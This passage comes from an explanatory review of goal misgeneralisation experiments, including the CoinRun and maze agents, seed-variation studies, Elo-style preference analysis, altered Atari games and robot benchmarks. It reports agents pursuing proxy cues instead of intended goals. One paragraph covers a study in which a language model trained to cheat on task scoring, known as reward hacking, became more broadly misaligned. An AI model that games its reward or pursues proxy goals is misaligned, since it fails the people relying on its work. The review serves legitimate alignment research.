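The researchers recorded the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the figure was just left of the wall, but the actor kept moving the figure through it. The critic had therefore learned to assign high value to the wall, while the actor had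 learned to move right.

If the critic's estimates had reflected the agent's goal, the agent would have stayed at the wall, but it did not do so in any of the 114 episodes. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch between the critic and the agent's behaviour could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned to value the right thing. They also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, but enemies and saws sometimes did too, so the maps are much weaker evidence than the wall experiment.

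### Corners, colours and keys

In the first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, which served as the cue. When they placed the cheese at random, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, using a larger region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large.

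This surprised the researchers, because going to the exact corner of those mazes no longer guaranteed reaching the cheese. Possibly the mouse learned to head for the right region and then look for the cheese, which would have worked in every training maze. Randomising the coin's position in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels, by contrast, put some coins far from the end. However, DeepMind's agents learned to follow the coin after training only on the last fifth of the level, so the effect of widening the region where the goal can appear varies between games and training methods.

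In the second maze experiment, the mouse trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not rely on position. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the mouse had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went for the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 81 to 94 per cent.

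This counts as misgeneralisation if the designers wanted the mouse to seek lines, but as success if they wanted it to seek yellow things. The reward was consistent with both goals, because every rewarded object in training was a yellow line. The experiment therefore measures which of two equally valid rules this training method favours.

The keys-and-chests experiment is different because the proxy is a step towards the goal. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. Only the chests earn reward. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to pick up the collected keys displayed in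 the corner of the screen.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it earned reward. This test separates the cue from the goal less sharply than the others, since an agent can collect every key and still open every chest. Collecting unneeded keys mainly slows the agent down, so a tester who counted only opened chests might see little wrong. Counting the agent's spare keys would show the problem more directly.

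### A misleading partner and a world without monsters

DeepMind's agent that followed an "anti-expert" to the wrong spheres, described earlier, was trained in a 3D world with five target locations and various obstacles. Its partner disappeared at a random moment during training, so the agent had to remember the correct order. The agent received no reward for following its partner, but its network was also trained to predict where the partner was, which may have made the partner an especially easy cue to use.

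In the test, the partner stayed for the whole episode. The researchers ran the agent 100 times with each type of partner. With the anti-expert, the agent scored far below a policy that moved at random. A confused agent would not normally do so badly, since doing nothing or wandering usually earned a score of about 0 or 1.

The researchers also turned the agent's view upside down to show how it behaves in this world when confused, and it got stuck near the top of the map. The same network had collected penalties competently when its partner changed. Comparing this with the incompetence in the upside-down test gives readers more reason to describe the penalty-collecting as goal-directed.

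In DeepMind's Monster Gridworld, the game with apples and shields mentioned earlier, the situation changes without the tester intervening. The agent starts on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains a point for each apple and loses one for colliding with a monster, but if it has a shield, the collision uses up the shield and destroys the monster. Monsters sometimes move twice in a turn, so the agent cannot rely on outrunning them. The best policy is to collect shields until the monsters are gone, then collect apples.

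The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them for 200 steps. Trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters after the first 25 steps, a situation that the agent trained on 25-step episodes had hardly seen. That agent went on collecting more shields and fewer apples than the agent trained on 200 steps. The agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

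An agent moving at random also picks up some shields, so the experiment included one for comparison. Once the monsters were gone, the agents with longer training collected shields at about the same rate as the random agent, as one would expect if shields were no longer a goal for them. The number of shields the 25-step agent collected beyond the random agent's count is therefore better evidence of a proxy goal than its total. Its training included evidence against that goal, since it sometimes earned points for eating apples and never earned any for picking up a shield. But a preference for shields reduced its score so little in 25 steps that training did not remove it.

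In a related game, an agent earned a point for every tree it chopped down, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. The agent learned continuously and the game never restarted. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more points. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost no points for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. When the researchers set the lowest regrowth rate to zero, the forest never recovered. Testing the unskilled agent in a full forest would not have revealed the problem, because the agent depleted the forest only after it became skilled.

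### Does the network register the cheese?

A mouse that goes to the wrong corner may not see the cheese, or may see it and go elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) investigates these two possibilities in one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network had 3.5 million parameters, and during its training the cheese was always somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares.

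Mini and colleagues first studied the agent's behaviour. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route leads from the start to the cheese and only one to the corner. They looked for the "decision square" where the two routes split. They discarded mazes without one, and mazes with the cheese in the training region, which left about 5,200. This design also largely solves CoinRun's problem with accidental success, because a mouse heading for the corner has to turn away from the cheese.

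The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so describing it simply as a corner-seeker is misleading. It is closer to the mixed robot, which responds to both objects. Three distances helped to predict where the mouse would go: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top right square, and the distance from the decision square to the cheese, measured both in steps and in a straight line. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when these distances were greater. A statistical model using all three predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

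Mini and colleagues suspect that the mouse is drawn to cheese that looks close on the screen, even if the path to it is long. For an ideal maze-solver, only the number of steps would matter. The evidence for this is modest, since leaving out the straight-line distance from the decision square lowered the model's accuracy only to 81.7 per cent. But the overall pattern means that a test's result can depend on where the cheese is placed. A tester who put it near the corner would report that the mouse seeks cheese, while one who put it far away would more often report that the mouse seeks the corner.

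The researchers then looked inside the network, which about halfway through holds 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. They picked out by eye 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To check whether the network used these channels, they replaced the values in them with values from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. When they raised just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that matched that number's position.

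The network therefore represents where the cheese is. Parts of the network outside these channels must also track it, because moving the actual cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than editing the channels did. The result was less striking when the researchers averaged over every square of the maze. Swapping the channels changed the probabilities of moves by an average of 1.26 per cent when the cheese positions were chosen at random and 0.88 per cent when they matched, a smaller difference than the researchers had expected.

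Mini and colleagues call the channels representations of a goal, but they could equally be a record of where the cheese is, which other parts of the network may or may not act on. One of their experiments fits this reading well. They calculated the difference between the network's internal values with and without the cheese, then subtracted it while the mouse was moving. The mouse then usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. If the values measured the strength of a goal, adding the difference might be expected to make the mouse pursue cheese more, but it did not.

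The failure may arise closer to the output. The post *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes channels in the last convolutional layer of the same network that correspond to going up, down, left or right. These directions led to the cheese when it was in the training region, but often led to the top right when it was elsewhere. The cheese's position thus seems to be available halfway through the network but often does not determine the final move.

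In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain. The agent asked mostly at the end wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of a level. The researchers then trained two helper programs on the test levels to decide when the expert should take over. The program given the screen image called the expert 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal activations called the expert 6.1 per cent of the time with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it, usually near ledges.

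Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state seems not to represent the coin, but they used values from near the end of the network, so earlier layers could still represent it. If they are right, the difference between the games may come from where the objects were placed during training. The cheese moved around within its region, so the mouse had to detect it to finish quickly. The coin was always beside the wall, so the agent didn't need to detect it. The two agents fail similar crossed tests but might need different repairs, since the mouse would have to learn to act on the cheese it already detects, while the other agent would have to learn to detect the coin.

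### How many crossed levels does training need?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens when crossed levels are rare in training but not absent. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly there and still do badly on the intended goal. When such levels are rare, following the proxy lowers the average score only slightly, as with the occasional crossed practice room in the robot example. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1 per cent of levels are distinguishing, always following the proxy lowers the average by at most 0.01. Training that accepts any agent within 0.02 of the best possible average score may therefore produce one that always follows the proxy.

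The experiments used three simplified maze games: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. Ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels produced goal misgeneralisation in the corner and keys games until about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished the goal from the cue. In the dish game, 1 per cent was enough to prevent it, and in CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough. These figures suggest that there is no general safe proportion.

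Their remedy is to train on levels with high *regret*, which is the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. If the mouse runs to the corner while the cheese is within reach elsewhere, its regret is high. If a wall seals off the cheese, its regret is zero, because no mouse could do better. A search for high regret can therefore find levels where the cue and the goal conflict, even if nobody has identified the cue, whereas a search for low scores would also select impossible mazes. The researchers prove that an agent trained to minimise its worst-case regret cannot misgeneralise its goal within the range of levels the search can reach.

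The search requires the best possible score. When the researchers calculated it exactly, their most flexible method worked in all three games, even when only 1 in 100,000 training levels was distinguishing. When they estimated it from the agent's best past attempts, that method did worse than ordinary training in the keys game. The agent had rarely done well by luck in levels with few chests, so the estimate gave little indication that a higher score was possible. Marking a crossed test involves the same difficulty, because a low score is evidence of a wrong goal only if a higher score was possible.

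Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether their failing agents were pursuing a proxy goal or had merely become incompetent. Some of the test mazes had no route to the cheese, so they used agents trained only on distinguishing levels to show what score to expect at best. They also checked that the failing agents still did well on ordinary levels, and scored them on the proxy goal, which they had never rewarded in training. Scores on the proxy rose as scores on the intended goal fell, whereas an incompetent agent would have done badly on both.

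An agent with a good average can still fail at particular positions. The researchers made 122 versions of one maze, each with the cheese in a different place. Agents trained with the better methods reached the cheese in more positions, but some still had "blind spots" where they missed it. The researchers tested only one trained agent per training set-up and one arrangement of walls, so the results can show that blind spots exist but not how common they are.

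The design of a game can also make failure more likely. In the dish game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network the dish's position in six input grids and the cheese's position in only one, to encourage the agent to follow the dish and produce a clearer case of misgeneralisation. The DeepMind researchers likewise say that they designed many of their examples to fail, and that such examples are little evidence of how likely the failure is in practice. Brown and Young took a broader approach, training agents with more than 100 pipelines and testing each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

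## Studies of many training runs: which feature an agent ends up following

Most of the game experiments tested one or a few trained networks. Such tests can show that a training method sometimes produces an agent that follows the cue, but not how often. A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples. Because of underspecification, changing only the seed can change which rule the network learns.

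Testing one agent on more levels does not solve this problem. Testing an agent on a thousand levels measures its behaviour precisely, but it is still a sample of one from the agents the method could have produced. If a tester trains one agent and it does not follow the cue, the method could still produce cue-followers up to 95 per cent of the time, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If none of ten agents follows the cue, the limit falls to 26 per cent, and if none of a hundred does, it falls to 3 per cent.

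*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) shows how easily small samples can mislead. The paper compares two groups of five training runs on a simulated running robot. All ten runs used the same algorithm and differed only in their seed, yet the groups' average performance differed significantly (p = 0.0016). If each group had used a different algorithm, most readers would have concluded that one was better. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that a confidence interval around an average mainly shows how precisely researchers know the average, not how much individual agents differ.

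### A hundred copies of one language model

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all started from the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

A model can do well on this task by assuming that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all of the other's words. To make this shortcut fail, the researchers used pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", which share every word although neither implies the other.

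On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On pairs where word overlap gave the wrong answer, scores ranged from 5 to 55 per cent, and on simple swaps of subject and object they ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so even the best copies had not mastered the grammar. The seed mattered much less for some constructions than for others. For example, no copy scored above 4 per cent when the first sentence was passive.

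*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 copies. The copies that relied on word overlap and those that generalised better lay in separate regions of the loss landscape, which is the network's error as a function of its weights. This suggests that training produced two distinct solutions.

How much the seed matters depends on the training data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. In the training questions, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front gave the same answer as following English grammar. The models were also trained to copy statements, and the researchers varied how many of these had a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". They trained 50 models on each mixture,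 and every model scored perfectly on the ordinary test.

None of the 50 models learned the grammatical rule without such clauses, but most did when the copied statements had only such clauses. On some mixtures of the two kinds of statement, the models that settled on a rule scored either about 100 or about 0 per cent on the crossed test. Others switched back and forth between the rules during training, so their results depended on when training stopped.

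### Colour, shape and the seed

In the yellow-gem maze of Langosco and colleagues, the mouse usually chose the yellow gem, which had the familiar colour, over a red line, which had the familiar shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a weakness in this test. The mouse often could not have seen the line, because the software shrinks each image before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared in about half and the gem in only about a fifth.

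Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a 5-by-5 maze in which both objects were always visible. The maze also cut training time per agent from 40 hours to 40 minutes on a graphics processor, so they could train over 1,000 agents. In the main experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each on 1,000 levels. An agent heading for the line stepped on an invisible second object about 20 per cent of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object in 80 per cent of levels as a full preference.

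Most agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original study, though several had no preference and still navigated well. When the line was green, many agents chose it over the gem. This is probably because a screen makes yellow from red and green light, which the network receives as separate channels. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel can also find a green line, but not a red one.

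With black backgrounds, the agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line. This preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often they chose a yellow gem over a red line. Much of the apparent preference for shape or colour therefore came from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. This explanation is incomplete, because another 100 agents trained on a red line, which was visible in only one channel, still split between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not explain why.

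They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Exactly one agent was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A tester who picked ten of the agents at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including it.

### Measuring 276 choices

Brown and Young varied the training goals instead of the seed. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes towards an object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. This gave 12 possible goals, and they trained one agent on each. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, chosen from the eight red or black ones, which added 96 agents. The main analysis covers these 108 agents. Another 190 agents, for a total of 298, had at least one stage of training with a distractor, a second object that earned no reward.

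Each test maze contained two objects. The researchers added one new colour and two new shapes, so there were 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. They ran each agent 100 times on every pair and recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

To summarise these choices, they gave each object an *Elo score*, a rating best known from chess. If two objects have scores V_A and V_B, the predicted probability that the agent chooses A is:

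P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If two objects have equal scores, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of reaching one rather than the other. A lead of 200 points raises that chance to 76 per cent for the higher-scoring object. "Neither" counts as a third object, with its score fixed at zero. Suppose an agent reaches A in 60 runs, B in 20 and neither in 20. Then A beats both B and "neither" by 60 to 20, and B ties with "neither". The agent usually ignores an object with a negative score.

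Scores like these make sense only if an agent's choices are reasonably consistent, which they would not be if it preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To check for consistency, the researchers fitted each agent's scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object it would reach more often in each of the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73 per cent of those pairs, excluding any where the observed difference was below 10 percentage points. Training had never rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between unfamiliar objects.

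### What the agents preferred

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses, but the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. To check whether this held generally, Brown and Young compared agents whose training differed only in whether the first goal had a given feature. Agents whose first goal had the feature valued it much more at the end of training.

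When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and hindered learning about new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that already expects food after a sound learns little about a light that later accompanies the sound. The training records fit this explanation. Performance often dropped when the goal changed, but sometimes it did not, because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new goal.

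Each of these agents had only one seed, so a difference between two of them could be due to chance. The averages across many agents are stronger evidence.

Neural networks don't always prefer shape. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour, shape, size and orientation predicted the label equally well. Three network designs, each trained from ten random starts, all relied mainly on colour. A feature's influence depends partly on how easily the network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, gave an image network two coloured objects that both helped to predict the label. The network relied too much on the larger object, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. A tester therefore can't assume a preference found with one set of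 drawings will hold with another.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young then asked whether they could predict an agent's preferences from its sequence of goals alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them:

1. Give all ten numbers the same starting value.
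2. Calculate the value v of the training goal from these numbers and a *saliency matrix*. The matrix sets how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far learning one affects another.
3. Convert the value into the probability that the agent reaches the goal rather than nothing, which is e^v ÷ (1 + e^v).
4. Adjust the numbers in small steps to raise this probability. A second term in the objective rewards some randomness and stops the probability from approaching 100 per cent.
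5. For a second stage, continue from the numbers that the first stage produced.
6. Use the final numbers to predict the choice between any two objects.

An outer calculation fits 57 settings, including the matrix, to the observed choices. All agents share these settings, so predictions for two agents differ only because their training differed.

A simplified example shows how the method produces both persistence and blocking. Suppose the features are equally easy to learn and do not affect one another, all values start at zero, and training continues until the goal's value reaches 1. Each stage then adds the amount still needed to reach 1, split equally between the goal's colour and shape.

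| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the red cross already has a value of 0.50 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Only 0.50 is left to learn, so the cross shape gains half as much value as in the first row. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it.

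In the fitted matrix, some features are easier to learn than others. If learning starts from zero, training on a red cross would give about two thirds of the value to the shape, while training on a red diamond would give slightly more than half to the colour. These splits match the preferences of the two agents described above.

The next table compares the method with simpler ones. The figures measure the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, and zero would be a perfect prediction. For the middle column, the researchers fitted the settings on three quarters of the training sequences and predicted the rest. For the last column, they fitted the settings only on agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two.

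| Method | Unseen training sequences | Two stages predicted from one |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Knowing the first goal clearly improves the predictions, but knowing which goal came first adds little on average. The method could still be improved, since scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices had a mismatch of 0.092.

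With settings fitted to all the data, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71 per cent of clear-cut pairs. This fell to 79.03 per cent when the researchers left out the "neither" outcome. Both percentages come from the same agents used to fit the settings, so the table is a better guide to how the method performs on unseen training sequences. However, the mismatch on unseen sequences was only slightly higher than the 0.151 on the fitted data.

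### A goal or a ranking of salience?

An agent may choose a red cross over a blue ring because it pursues red crosses, or because red crosses attract it slightly more than blue rings do. Consistent choices don't show which explanation is right, since a moth that always flew to the brighter of two lamps would also pass the coherence test.

Agents in Brown and Young's study could ignore both objects, and on average they did not pursue most objects, so a positive score shows more than a preference for one object over the other. Agents with the same design also ranked the same objects differently after different training, so visibility alone cannot explain the scores.

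Under the intentional stance, whether these preferences count as goals depends on what else they help us predict. An agent pursuing red crosses should travel farther to reach one even when a blue ring is closer, while an agent merely drawn to whatever stands out may switch to the ring. Brown and Young placed objects at random and pooled the results, so their scores don't distinguish between these agents. To tell them apart, a tester would have to vary the distances, as with the delivery robot that drove to whichever object was nearer.

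### From mazes to large models

Some large language models show a similar persistence. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during training. The first stage, in which the models imitated example answers, largely set these opinions. In one model, it raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of the stage. Later training on people's preferences between answers usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar opinions, but it did change the models when the researchers made those opinions differ clearly. The mazes in the agents' second stage of training were like the usual preference data, because they gave an agent no reason to stop valuing blue diamonds.

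However, a maze agent starts with random weights, while a language model already has many associations when its later training begins. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on documents that presented reward hacking, or cheating on a task's scoring, as acceptable. They hoped this would stop the model from becoming broadly misaligned when later training taught it to cheat. Instead, misalignment scores were higher with the documents (0.37 to 0.55 over four runs) than without them (0.25 to 0.36 over five runs). Of the 126 ways to divide the nine scores into groups of four and five, the actual division produces the largest gap, which gives p = 0.008. This calculation correctly treats each training run, not each test answer, as one observation.

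In another experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, and the model adopted those views after it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that earlier training can steer later learning predictably when it adds a new association, but its effects are unpredictable when it must override an old one. The maze agents also began their second stage with old associations, but only from training on one earlier goal. Brown and Young did not try latent policy gradients on language models, which have far more associations to override.

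Larger models may vary less between seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, replaced the final layers of two Qwen models with random weights and retrained each model 80 times on data that included some multiple-choice questions. Copies of the smaller model split into two groups, one of which failed to answer in the right format. Copies of the larger model consistently did about as well as guessing or better. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that the predictions of larger models grew more alike late in training, while those of smaller models did not. But these studies measured question answering and ordinary text prediction, and the 100 copies of BERT also performed alike until they were tested on examples where the cue no longer predicted the right answer.

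Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that repeating their experiments on the most advanced models would be infeasible. Developers could use less compute by repeating only the last stage of training, as McCoy and colleagues did, but this may understate the variation between runs. McCoy and colleagues suspected that their copies would have differed even more if they had also repeated BERT's original training.

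## Experiments that change the surroundings: new layouts, simpler games, rearranged robot tasks

A delivery robot might succeed in 98 per cent of its practice rooms but only 50 per cent of the rooms in a new building. It may have relied on something the new building lacks, such as a fixed route. But the new building may also have narrower doors and more clutter, which would make even a robot with the right goal fail more often. The drop alone does not show whether the robot learned a shortcut or faced a harder task.

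One remedy is to make the new situation easier than the old one. If the engineer clears away furniture and widens the doors, a robot that seeks parcels should do at least as well as before, and greater difficulty can't explain a drop in performance. She still has to check that the new version is easier, for example by testing people on both.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari 2600 console games, which researchers have long used to train and compare game-playing agents. The games' source code is not public, so the researchers changed values in the console's simulated memory while a game was running. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) had introduced the tool for this in *HackAtari*, with 50 variations of 16 games. By 2025 the tool offered more than 224 variations of 33 games.

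### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The agent's opponent is a simple program that moves its paddle up or down toward the ball, so the paddle's height is usually close to the ball's. An agent can therefore return the ball by tracking either the ball or the opponent's paddle.

To separate the two, the researchers froze the opponent whenever the ball was moving towards the agent and released it once the agent had returned the ball. The ball still obeyed the same rules, so an agent that tracked it should have played as well as before. Scores in Pong run from −21 to 21. An agent trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, scored 18 in the ordinary game and −15 against the frozen opponent. Agents trained with four other algorithms also lost heavily, but one trained with IMPALA fell only from 9 to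 6.

The frozen opponent did not make the game harder to win. New PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained against it scored 18.1, compared with 16.0 for agents trained and tested on the ordinary game. Like the comparison agents of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, these new agents show what score is achievable.

Observers had missed the problem because they relied on importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's decision. In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent tracked the ball and aimed past the opponent. But the maps don't show how the network uses each object. They would highlight the opponent's paddle whether the agent was aiming away from it or using it to estimate the ball's height. Freezing the paddle distinguishes the two, because an agent that used it only for aiming would still reach the ball.

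### How people did on the altered games

Blüml and colleagues recruited people online to play 15 games, each with one altered version. Each person practised a single game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, then played the altered version for 15. The paper reports 128 participants in two places and 134 in a third. The figure of 128 is better supported, since according to the appendix 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, such as of people who had clearly stopped playing. That is eight or nine people per game.

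People scored higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. The exceptions were Bank Heist, where their average fell from 269 to 242, and Ms. Pac-Man, where it fell from 997 to 674. The altered Bank Heist added police cars that constantly chased the player, but robberies also earned more, so it was not clearly easier. Ms. Pac-Man had a new maze. The researchers suggest that players were tired, or that they had learned a safe path that did not work in the new maze, which would be a milder version of the route-repeater's mistake.

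The agents did much worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learned from ordinary screen images, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. The researchers calculated the change after subtracting the score of an agent that moved at random:

change = [(altered score − random altered score) − (original score − random original score)] ÷ |original score − random original score|

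One of the ten losses appears to be an artefact of this formula. In Bowling, IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, but the random agent's rose from 63 to 90, so the formula gives a loss of about 57 per cent. In the other nine games, IMPALA's raw score fell by about three quarters or more.

The human comparison has weaknesses too. Everyone played the original version first, and no group played it twice, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. People could also adapt during the 15 minutes, whereas the agents had stopped learning. In nine of the 15 games, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for people's two scores overlap, but this is less of a problem because the control requires only that people do no worse on the altered version. For Ms. Pac-Man, where people did worse, retraining provides better evidence. In Delfosse and colleagues' earlier experiment, PPO agents trained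 on a changed maze scored 2,228 there, close to the 2,312 that agents trained on the original maze scored in the original. The agents trained on the original scored only 456 in the changed maze.

### Does a drop on an easier version prove a shortcut?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently relied on shortcuts. But a game that is easier for a person can still contain images that are unfamiliar to a network. The table compares scores on the original and altered versions of seven games. The "masked" agent learned with PPO from images that marked only where the objects were, so colour changes could not affect it.

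| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA | Masked PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent freezes | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → 12 |
| Boxing: player turns red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 256 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 |
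| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 4,227 → 548 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 1,192 → 0 |

The colour changes didn't alter the rules, and people played about as well as before, but PPO's scores fell almost to those of random play. The agent received greyscale images, so the red player appeared only as a different shade of grey. Turning all the bricks in Breakout red didn't hurt its performance, so the agent seems to have needed a familiar shade only for the objects it had to locate. If an agent can't find its own paddle, its low score reflects a capability failure and is not evidence that it was pursuing something other than the ball.

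Unfamiliar colours can't explain every failure, however. The masked agent was unaffected by the colour changes but still scored 0 in an altered version of Freeway, a game about guiding a chicken across a road, in which all the traffic is stopped. It had never seen stationary cars in training, so it may have failed because the arrangement was unfamiliar. Other Freeway results also suggest this. M-DQN, another algorithm, scored under 1 in this version but 40 in a different one with stopped cars, while IMPALA scored 35 in the first and 11 in the second. If both agents had simply depended on moving traffic, they should have failed in both versions.

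When researchers moved the protective shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right, the score of an agent trained with DQN fell from 4,173 to 475, while people did slightly better than they had with the original layout. The agent may have memorised actions that worked only with the shields in their usual place.

Kangaroo raises a different problem, because removing the monkeys also removed a source of points. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her joey, but the game also awards points for punching monkeys. Without monkeys, the agents scored nothing, while people climbed to the joey. But training had rewarded the agents for fighting, so the fault lies at least partly in the reward by Koch and colleagues' practical test, which scores the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. Retraining doesn't work as a control here. Agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained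 without monkeys or coconuts also scored 0, probably because they reached the joey too rarely to learn that it earned points.

A drop in performance on an easier version shows that the agent has not learned a rule that works across both versions, but it doesn't identify the rule it did learn. The evidence for a shortcut is stronger in Pong than in most of the other games because the researchers had named the cue and changed only its behaviour. Recording where the agent's paddle went could strengthen that evidence further. If the agent was following its opponent, its paddle should have ended up at a height that matched the opponent's frozen paddle, a pattern that a merely confused agent would not show.

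### Moving objects on a robot's table

Some robots also receive written instructions, which they might ignore. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces the robot's movements. Developers often compare these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket, and many now score above 90 per cent.

LIBERO hardly changes the surroundings between training and testing. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) examines one of its ten-task suites. In six of the tasks, the target object is in the same place in all 50 test episodes, less than a millimetre from its position in training. A robot that always reached for that spot would do well on those tasks.

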